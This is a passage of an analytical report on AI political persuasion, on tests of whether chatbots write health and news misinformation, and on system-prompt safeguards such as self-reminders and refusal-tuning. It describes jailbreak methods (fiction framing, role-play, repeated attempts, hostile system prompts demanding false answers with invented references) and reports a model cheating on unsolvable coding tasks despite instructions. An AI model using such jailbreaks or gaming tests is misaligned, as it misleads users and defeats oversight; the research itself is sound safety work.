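Language models may persuade people more through conversation than through single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes an experiment in which conversations worked no better than a single basic argument.

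Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, and the most effective was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be persuasive, but it made the models less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

The errors seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore gain little from outright lies, and a safeguard that made models perfectly truthful could leave much of their persuasive power intact. A legitimate campaign that asks for the most persuasive case possible may also spread falsehoods unintentionally.

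*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tested models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The gap remained after eight hours of coaching, but closed when the models were limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed. This limit cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

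Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Chatbots have also outperformed a campaign-style video, not just debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The instruction to use facts didn't help every model, and it reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. In the first of the paper's two experiments, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every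 conversation. This is unsurprising, since people routinely campaign on the issues involved, college tuition and the minimum wage.

### Whether cheaper propaganda does more harm

All this evidence concerns what happens once someone is reading or chatting. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, largely because few people reach that point. They addressed the common worries that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

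On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants it can already find more than they have time to read. The average internet user sees very little, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, sees most of it.

The known cases mostly support this. Disclosed networks have rarely found many readers, however much they published. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election. CopyCop later produced more than four times as much. But the agency's output reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, where it ran many pages and groups.

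However, the argument assumes that an article has to be read to do harm. DC Weekly's rewritten news could help the operators even if hardly anyone read it, because it made the site a more believable source for the yacht story. Several similar sites appeared soon after the BBC exposed DC Weekly. If a model makes a convincing news site easy to replace, it also helps with distribution, and exposing a site achieves less. Nobody has tested whether a false story spreads further from a site full of ordinary news than from a nearly empty one, so it is unknown how much the model helps.

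Quantity could also matter because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that propagandists will use AI to repeat a message in different words across many accounts. But the effect still depends on the same people seeing several versions.

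Goldstein and colleagues make a different point, which is that propagandists can spend what they save on writing on fake accounts and websites. Suppose writing takes up a share *s* of a fixed budget, and a model makes it free. The money available for distribution then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If writing took 20% of the budget, the operators can spend 25% more on distribution, and if it took 80%, they can spend five times as much. DC Weekly would have saved little because it was already copying its news, while an agency that wanted original articles for 70 newspapers would have saved far more. The extra spending helps only if it attracts real readers, which the LKM agency's hundreds of fake accounts evidently didn't.

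Simon and colleagues pointed out that propagandists could already make their material look professional, and that AI would also help reliable news outlets. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, the researchers estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. The article experiments fit this view, since the models roughly matched existing propaganda. The debating results show a gain in quality, but in the follow-up sample the models' immediate effect was less than twice that of the human persuaders. Reach varies far more than quality. Of the Rybar posts from a single prompt, one had about 2,600 times as many views as another. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach also varies far more than persuasiveness for digital content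 in general.

The threshold of 20 to 100 is less helpful for judging a single operation, because it concerns the balance of everything the public reads. A false story about Zelensky's yachts could do harm by influencing just a few legislators who vote on aid to Ukraine.

Simon and colleagues were largely right about tailored messages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. But in a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". The Iranian exiles in Anthropic's report have since used Claude to hold political conversations with an activist's contacts. Given how persuasive conversation is, the use they set aside may now be the most worrying one.

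Propagandists have difficulty getting people to talk. Participants in the 2026 debating experiments were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign but hardly transformative, though the estimate predates the experiments in which models beat the debaters. The exiles avoided much of the cost of reaching people by imitating someone whose contacts already wanted to talk to him.

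*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because people will still read little political news and lasting changes of opinion will still be hard to produce. It makes an exception for groups with few resources, because AI removes limits on what they can produce. The one-person operation in Bangladesh is an example, although investigators found no evidence that it reached a wider audience.

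Simon and colleagues also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. The experiments described here have the same limitation, since all the participants were British or American. They are little help in predicting how a villager in Bangladesh would respond to an invented livestream, or how a listener in the Central African Republic would respond to a radio station with few competitors.

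## Tests of whether chatbots will write false news and health claims

The persuasion experiments measured how model-written text affects people. Other researchers have tested whether chatbots will write false text at all. Their results often combine the error rate, which is the share of sincere questions that get a false answer, with the compliance rate, which is the share of requests for falsehoods that succeed. Only the compliance rate measures resistance to misuse.

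Health myths, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, are useful for testing whether chatbots will comply with requests for misinformation. The facts are settled, so a model that writes such a claim is unlikely to lack the correct information.

### Health chatbots told to give false answers

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested five models through the developer interface: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, xAI's Grok Beta and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They wrote a system prompt telling each model to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone. According to the University of South Australia (UniSA, 2025), where Modi works, the prompt also told the models to include made-up references to reputable sources.

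The researchers then asked each model ten health questions, twice each, and found that 88 of the 100 answers were health disinformation. Four of the models gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude did so 8 times. The false claims included that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Claude's 40% is a rough figure because it comes from ten questions and one set of instructions, but it shows that a model of that generation could sometimes resist giving false answers.

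The person typing here is the victim, whereas in most of the cases of misuse described so far that person wanted the harmful text. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) points out that users can't see the system prompt, so someone who asks a clinic's website whether sunscreen causes cancer can't know that the site's owner ordered a wrong answer. The safeguard therefore has to work against whoever writes the system prompt. Safety instructions in that prompt don't help, because the attacker would leave them out.

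The remaining safeguards are the model's own refusals, any filters the provider runs, and checks on the customer's account. Modi and colleagues call for better screening of answers. This should be more feasible for health myths than for news, because developers can list known myths in advance, such as the claim that 5G causes infertility. The filter would still have to distinguish answers that repeat a myth from those that refute it. Refusing instructions to give false answers would also inconvenience few honest customers. A nursing school might want a chatbot that makes mistakes for students to catch, but it could accept one that reveals them at the end. None of these safeguards would stop someone who runs Llama, an open-weight model, on their own computer.

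The researchers also found that they could set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT. Some chatbots already available to the public there gave false health answers 97% of the time, according to RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*. The researchers had searched for chatbots that seemed to give disinformation, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often the typical chatbot in the store does so.

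### The same requests in 2023 and 2025

An earlier study tested the more familiar threat of a user asking an ordinary consumer chatbot for health disinformation. Menz and colleagues ran it in 2023 and published it in the BMJ in 2024. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both wrote disinformation when asked directly. Claude 2 refused every request, direct or indirect. Microsoft's Copilot refused the direct requests, even though it used GPT-4, the same model as ChatGPT. Safeguards that each company had added around the model probably explain the difference.

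In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), Modi, Alex and colleagues repeated the test on six chatbots in November 2025. They used 90 requests on six topics, such as the claim that alkaline diets cure cancer. Thirty requests were direct, and 60 were indirect, asking for the text as fiction or in a character's voice. An answer counted as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer. Two reviewers scored the answers independently and never disagreed.

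| Chatbot | Direct requests (of 30) | Indirect requests (of 60) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Gemini | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Copilot | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 52 | 66 |

Gemini refused every direct request and fulfilled nearly every indirect one. A test with only direct requests would have ranked it equal to ChatGPT and Claude, although a determined user could get around its refusals by rewording the request. Novelists may have good reasons to ask for a character who believes in quack cures, and a chatbot could have helped them and still scored zero, because a clear disclaimer was enough to pass.

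Copilot had gotten worse at refusing direct requests since 2023, while ChatGPT had improved. Both used recent OpenAI models, so a newer model evidently doesn't guarantee better safeguards in every product that uses it.

The perfect scores for ChatGPT and Claude don't show that the weakness in the developer interface is gone. The companies controlled the system prompt in this test, but the researchers controlled it in the earlier one. The requests also dated from 2023, so developers had time to learn from them.

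Each request also got only one attempt, but real users can keep trying. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a test with four consecutive rounds of attempts to obtain medical disinformation. Two DeepSeek models produced nearly all of the disinformation requested. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, refused in all four rounds in only 15 of 50 cases, or 30%. If attempts were independent, a model that refused each one with a probability of about 74% would give the same result, since $0.74^4 \approx 0.30$, and would produce disinformation for 70% of users who tried four times. Real attempts aren't independent, but a single-attempt test is likely to make a chatbot look safer than it is.

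### How NewsGuard tests chatbots on the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has been auditing chatbots since July 2024. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. NewsGuard uses ten false claims that are spreading online about politics, health, international affairs or companies, and gives each chatbot three prompts about each claim, or 30 in all.

An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail. A malicious prompt asks for material that would spread the claim, such as a news story, and sometimes includes wording meant to get around the safeguards. NewsGuard's analysts score each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it advises caution.

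Some observers have complained that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is deliberate, because real users have assumptions and sometimes bad intentions. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but including them means the combined result doesn't measure how often a chatbot will mislead an ordinary user.

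NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It runs its own news chatbot, which it promotes by saying that the leading chatbots give false information on controversial news a third of the time.

### Fewer non-answers and more false ones

In August 2025 the ten chatbots in the audit repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes both changes to chatbots gaining the ability to search the web. They stopped declining questions about recent events and began drawing on unreliable sites, some of which propagandists had created for chatbots to use.

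But correct answers also became more common. The chatbots debunked the false claim in the remaining 51% of cases in 2024 and 65% in 2025. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) also gives a broader "fail rate" that includes non-responses, and this rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots became much worse or somewhat better therefore depends on whether non-responses count as failures.

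Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on who is asking. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether a story is true loses a little when the chatbot declines to answer, and can look elsewhere. When a propagandist asks for a false article, the safeguard is meant to make the chatbot decline, yet the fail rate counts this as a failure. If the lost 31% were mostly refusals of innocent questions, readers may have gained overall, but if many were refusals of malicious requests, propagandists gained. The combined figures don't show how many were of each kind.

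The same scoring affects a more recent comparison. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. This censorship is bad for readers, but the fail rate does not distinguish it from writing propaganda.

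### Two chatbots with the same score

Even without non-responses, one overall rate can describe very different products. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Innocent prompts | Leading prompts | Malicious prompts | Overall false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Chatbot B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Chatbot A is of little use to a propagandist but is a poor source of news, so it needs better sources. Chatbot B is well informed but will write false stories for almost anyone who asks, so it needs better refusals or filters.

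Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested Mistral's Le Chat in English on ten false claims about the war in Iran. The chatbot gave false information in response to 1 of the 10 innocent prompts, 6 of the leading ones and 8 of the malicious ones. For example, it wrote a convincing news report that Iran had shot down an American F-15, when Kuwait's air defences had hit three of the jets by mistake.

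Le Chat wrote up eight false claims on request but got only one claim wrong when asked neutrally. It therefore handled at least seven of the eight correctly when the prompt was innocent, and better information would probably not have stopped it from writing them up. In French the number was at least eight, since it fulfilled nine malicious requests and again got one innocent question wrong.

However, some compliance may be factual error, since a chatbot that fails to identify a claim as false has no reason to refuse to write about it. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes a false claim that the French magazine Le Point had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. Claude repeated the claim in response to both a leading prompt and a malicious one, citing a pro-Kremlin site each time.

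Claude gave false information in response to 5 of 30 prompts about pro-Kremlin claims and 4 of 30 about pro-Iran claims. Malicious prompts produced 2 of the 5 false responses about pro-Kremlin claims and none of the 4 about pro-Iran claims. Ten malicious prompts are too few to show that Claude resisted Iranian propagandists better than Russian ones, because a chatbot that complied with one malicious request in five would still refuse ten in a row about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$).

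### Results from 2026

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate of false answers across 11 chatbots at just over 28%. In July, Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026) reported rates of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin for pro-China claims. The July figures cover only innocent and leading prompts, so they are error rates. They are lower than the 35% from August 2025, but the difference may come entirely from leaving out the malicious prompts.

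NewsGuard's published results for malicious prompts vary widely by product. Le Chat complied 80% of the time in English and 90% in French. Claude complied with 2 of 20 such prompts across the Russian and Iranian claims. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) audited voice assistants and found that ChatGPT Voice produced false claims on request 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. They credit access to accurate news sources for the difference. That may be part of the reason, but a chatbot can find the right answer and still write the false one when told to, as Le Chat did.

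A chatbot can also mislead without writing the false claim it was asked for. Lin and Blachez asked Inflection's chatbot to write a post making a false claim about a banquet held by Taiwan's foreign minister. It refused in English, but in Mandarin it ignored the request and recited the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China. It didn't write the false post in either language, so the two answers would get the same score on a measure of compliance.

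Chatbots' error rates also need to be compared with those of search engines, which people may well use instead. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 neutral and leading questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left a claim entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. A person who switched from searching to asking a chatbot might see less propaganda, even if the chatbot's error rate sounds alarming. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results.

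### Why the trend is uncertain

The rate of false answers in NewsGuard's audit was about 28% in June 2025 (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*), 20% in July (NewsGuard, 2025, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*), and 35% in August. The 15-point rise from July to August is almost as large as the 17-point rise NewsGuard reported for the whole year.

The chatbots probably didn't get that much worse in a month. NewsGuard tests different claims each time, and some are much harder than others. In June, six of the 11 chatbots repeated a claim, also published by the British newspaper The Telegraph, that flight data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. If every chatbot fails all three prompts about a single claim, that adds ten percentage points to the overall rate. The 330 answers in a typical audit are therefore much weaker evidence than 330 independent answers would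 be.

Each chatbot was tested with 30 prompts, so a single answer changes its rate by more than three percentage points. Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% in the year to August 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), an increase from two answers to five. Perplexity's change is harder to dismiss, because it had debunked every claim in August 2024, as The Decoder notes, and a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time.

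The products and the information available to them also change between audits. NewsGuard says that anyone repeating an audit weeks later will probably get different results, partly because accurate reports have appeared in the meantime. But accurate reports don't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models about false claims both before and after publishing articles on those claims.

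### What the developers replied

None of the ten companies in the August 2025 audit answered NewsGuard's request for comment. Anthropic later asked about the method of the Claude audit but had not answered NewsGuard's questions when the results came out. Google later told NPR that it disagreed with the method because the questions were "rare" and many of the answers marked as failures offered useful context and links.

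The first objection is reasonable for error rates, which should reflect what people normally ask. It matters less for compliance, since one person can do a lot with an unusual request, as the Bangladeshi operator did by generating at least 300 invented stories. The second objection depends on where the context appears in the answer. When NPR asked about the Ukrainian soldiers, Meta AI presented the report as real and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR that such caveats were better than nothing but doubted that they excused the rest of the answer.

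Mistral told Lin and Blachez that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy websites during conversations. These measures could reduce errors like those Le Chat made when it cited pro-Kremlin sites, but they would do little about the false stories it wrote on request despite having the correct information.

Microsoft's search engine no longer generates an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, and Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same questions may therefore show an improvement that doesn't extend to other false claims.

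## Safety instructions placed in the prompt

The researchers who got five models to give false health answers used a system prompt. Companies also put safety prompts there to prevent misuse. This is the simplest safeguard, because a company can write a safety prompt in a few minutes and it takes effect with the next message, without retraining.

### The self-reminder experiment

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested a safety prompt. Nearly all the jailbreaks they studied told ChatGPT to act as a character exempt from the usual rules. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if a user's text could put ChatGPT into a role, text wrapped around the user's message might keep it in a responsible one. They took the idea from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue that helps a person stick to an intended behaviour.

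The researchers added a reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, using two sentences before the user's message to ChatGPT and one after it. To test the reminder, they combined each of 58 jailbreaks from a public website with each of ten harmful requests, making 580 test messages. Some requests were for misinformation, such as fake news, and others were for material such as malicious software and deceptive emails. They ran the test five times on each of four models.

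| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder prevented between 65% and 77% of the successful attacks on the first three models, but only 20% of those on Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety when they trained it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned in training what it is being reminded of. If so, a safety prompt can strengthen trained refusals but can't replace them.

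The starting figure of 67% overstates how well a typical jailbreak worked, because the researchers kept only those that had succeeded against ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They also found misinformation harder to prevent than the other kinds of harm. A request for a false news report may not contain the kind of revealing words that often appear in requests for blackmail or malware.

The reminder did much less against a more elaborate attack. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses. For one set of addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of a simple jailbreak from 63% to 21%, but that of a multistep jailbreak only from 93% to 80%. The researchers also wrote two attacks aimed at the reminder, and it generally remained effective against both. Two attacks are a mild test, since real attackers can keep trying until something works.

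To test whether the reminder harmed ChatGPT's general performance, Xie and colleagues gave it 12 standard language tasks, including translation and summarising. The reminder changed the score by less than a point on eight of them. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers think the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious, so that it chose "neither" too often. The reminder also made ChatGPT talk more about its responsibilities as an AI.

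But none of these tasks involves a request that looks harmful. They can't show whether the reminder made ChatGPT refuse legitimate requests about topics such as encryption or vaccine myths, which a safety prompt is most likely to block by mistake.

All four models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) still uses the same wording as a baseline for a newer defence, including the instruction to be "a responsible ChatGPT", although none of the models it tests is ChatGPT.

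### Why an instruction enforces nothing

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer can therefore be written as

$$p(y \mid s, x)$$

where *y* is the answer, *s* is the safety text and *x* is the user's message. Changing *s* changes the probabilities, but every answer the model could have given before remains possible. This is different from a password on a file, which keeps the file closed however politely or cleverly someone asks for it.

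Models sometimes disregard an instruction even when no user is trying to undermine it. *Claude Code*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of programming problems that had no honest solution. When it was told not to cheat, it still cheated on 20%. The same kind of instruction reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 only from 45% to 37.5%.

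To see how a safety prompt affects different users, suppose one person asks a chatbot for ransomware and another asks for help encrypting their own backups. The effect of the safety text on each request can be written in terms of the odds of a refusal:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid s,x)}{P(\text{comply} \mid s,x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{P(\text{comply} \mid x)} + \delta(s,x)$$

Here δ is how much the text *s* pushes the model towards refusing the request *x*. Ideally, δ would be large for the ransomware request and zero or negative for the request about backups.

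Suppose that without safety text the model refuses the ransomware request 80% of the time and the backup request 2% of the time, and that adding the text quadruples the odds of refusal for both. The model then refuses the ransomware request 94% of the time, but it also refuses the backup request nearly 8% of the time, about four times as often as before. These figures are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern.

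The two people might also send exactly the same message, asking for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. Then *x* is the same for both, and so is the probability of each answer. Even well-written safety text cannot make the model respond to them differently unless something else in its input distinguishes them.

### How safety prompts change a model's internal state

Safety prompts might work by helping a model recognise harmful requests, or by making it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on eight open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each.

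The questions came in 100 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless question that used the same verb. For example, one pair asked how to construct a false narrative to deceive people and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two types of question were also about the same length, so a model couldn't tell them apart by length or format.

As a model processes a question, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, known as its internal representation. Zheng and colleagues took the list each model had produced just before it began to answer. They reduced each list to two numbers to plot every question as a point on a chart.

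Even without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups. Adding one didn't noticeably increase the separation, but it moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the part of the chart where the models tended to refuse. This supports the second explanation.

Across the eight models, Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 cut average compliance with the harmful questions from 37% to about 5%, but it also raised average refusals of the harmless ones from about 1% to 8%. Llama 2 itself already refused every harmful question without the prompt, so the prompt only increased its refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%.

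Zheng and colleagues then developed a correction called directed representation optimisation. A model converts each word of a safety prompt into numbers before processing it. The method leaves the model alone and adjusts those numbers directly, using the 200 questions as training examples. It first estimates which direction in the model's internal representation leads to refusal, which gives every question a refusal score. It then adjusts the prompt to minimise

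$$L = -l\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

where Δ is the change in a question's refusal score compared with the original prompt, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The label *l* is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. Only the first term counts for a harmful question, and it shrinks as the score rises. Only the second counts for a harmless question, and it shrinks as the score falls. The adjusted prompt therefore pushes the two kinds of question in opposite directions.

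The full method also penalises changes to the rest of the representation. Without this penalty, the quality of ordinary answers fell sharply.

The correction worked well on questions outside the training set. Applied to Meta's prompt, it cut average compliance with one set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. When the researchers added an automated jailbreak to the harmful requests, 54.1% succeeded without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the original prompt and 3.1% with the corrected one. In the invented example, a correction like this might multiply the odds of refusal by four for ransomware requests and divide them by four for backup requests. The model would then refuse 94% of the ransomware requests and 0.5% of the backup requests.

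However, a company can't get the same result by rewording the prompt. When the researchers translated the adjusted numbers back into the nearest words, they got the original prompt in 18 of 24 cases and a slightly different one in the other six. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model don't have. And because it learns from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, it doesn't help with a request that could be either.

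### Safety prompts on newer models

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) came to a similar conclusion by studying only the models' answers. They wrote 72 system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, asking about unclear requests or refusing unsafe ones, and tested them on 13 models. Some of the safe requests in their tests looked dangerous.

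They separated two things that an ordinary refusal rate mixes together. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, *c*, measures how reluctant it is to refuse anything.

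The choice of system prompt mostly affected *c* and had a much smaller, less consistent effect on *d′*. On average, *c* was 0.55 when the prompt told models to answer directly and 0.30 when it told them to refuse unsafe requests, and it was lower under the refusal prompt for all 13 models. With more precise wording, which added specific conditions and a default for uncertain cases, the models refused more, but *d′* rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be due to chance.

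For a model with a *d′* of 2.37, about the average in the study, moving *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. If one in a hundred dangerous-looking requests is really harmful, the stricter prompt would turn away about 36 more honest users for each additional harmful request it stopped. That may be justified to prevent mass murder, but probably not to prevent a poorly written fake news article.

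The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which each answered 850 requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the expense. They used a small model to classify the answers. Its labels matched a human checker's on just 69% of a sample, but they matched on 18 of the 21 answers that the checker called refusals.

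Developers of the most advanced models still rely on safety prompts. The system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a section on handling refusals. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the safety instructions on its chatbot website, claude.ai, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. Part of the improvement could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse requests in general, which a test of only harmful requests can't detect.

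Developers can also use a safety prompt to fix problems quickly, since editing a prompt is much faster than retraining a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, it found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely fixed these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to address them through training in later models.

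### Better explanations for refusals

Safety prompts effectively change how a model refuses. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) sent eight models 322 requests that would violate the laws of war. The models refused between 89% and 100% of them, but often without saying why. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% but explained why in only 8% of cases.

The researchers then added a system prompt that listed acts prohibited in war and told the models to mention, where relevant, that such acts were illegal. The share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation rose from 25% to 98%, and GPT-4o's rose from 36% to 92%. O3-mini reached only 32%, perhaps because its training had strongly reinforced short refusals.

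Some of this is unsurprising, since the prompt asked for the explanations that the researchers were counting. But the prompt also seems to have made at least one model refuse more often. Mistral Large refused 88.8% of the requests at first and 93.2% with an explanation once the prompt was added, so its total refusals rose by at least 4.4 percentage points.

An explanation of what triggered a refusal helps an honest user see what the model got wrong and rephrase the request. For example, someone encrypting backups could point out that the files are their own. But a criminal could falsely claim the same thing, and the explanation may help them do so.

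Contrary to the usual pattern, Mavi and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 94% of harmless requests with the safety prompt, up from 66% without it. Listing specific prohibited acts may have led the model to treat related questions as acceptable. Mavi and colleagues give this figure for only one model, though, and more explicit prompts didn't reliably help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the later tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth.

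The prompt was less reliable when a request combined an unlawful purpose with programming. Some models objected but still supplied part of the code. Counting refusals could miss these cases, since the objection and the code appear in the same answer.

### Keeping a chatbot to one job

Prompts can also help a chatbot stick to a narrow task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 jobs, such as answering a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt listed what the chatbot should and shouldn't handle. The researchers then asked relevant questions and unrelated exam questions, some of them disguised to look relevant.

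Many models answered the disguised questions. Lei and colleagues suspected that the user's message weakened the system prompt's influence because it came immediately before the answer. After the message, they therefore added a sentence telling the model to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table shows the results in English.

| Model | Relevant questions answered, before and after | Disguised questions refused, before and after |
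|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% → 79.7% | 76.4% → 99.3% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% → 84.4% | 27.8% → 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |

Qwen and Mistral improved on both measures, and Llama improved enormously on one while barely getting worse on the other. These results are better than a general push towards refusal would produce. A likely reason is that the system prompt described the chatbot's job in enough detail to determine whether a question was relevant. By contrast, a model asked for encryption code usually has no information about who owns the files.

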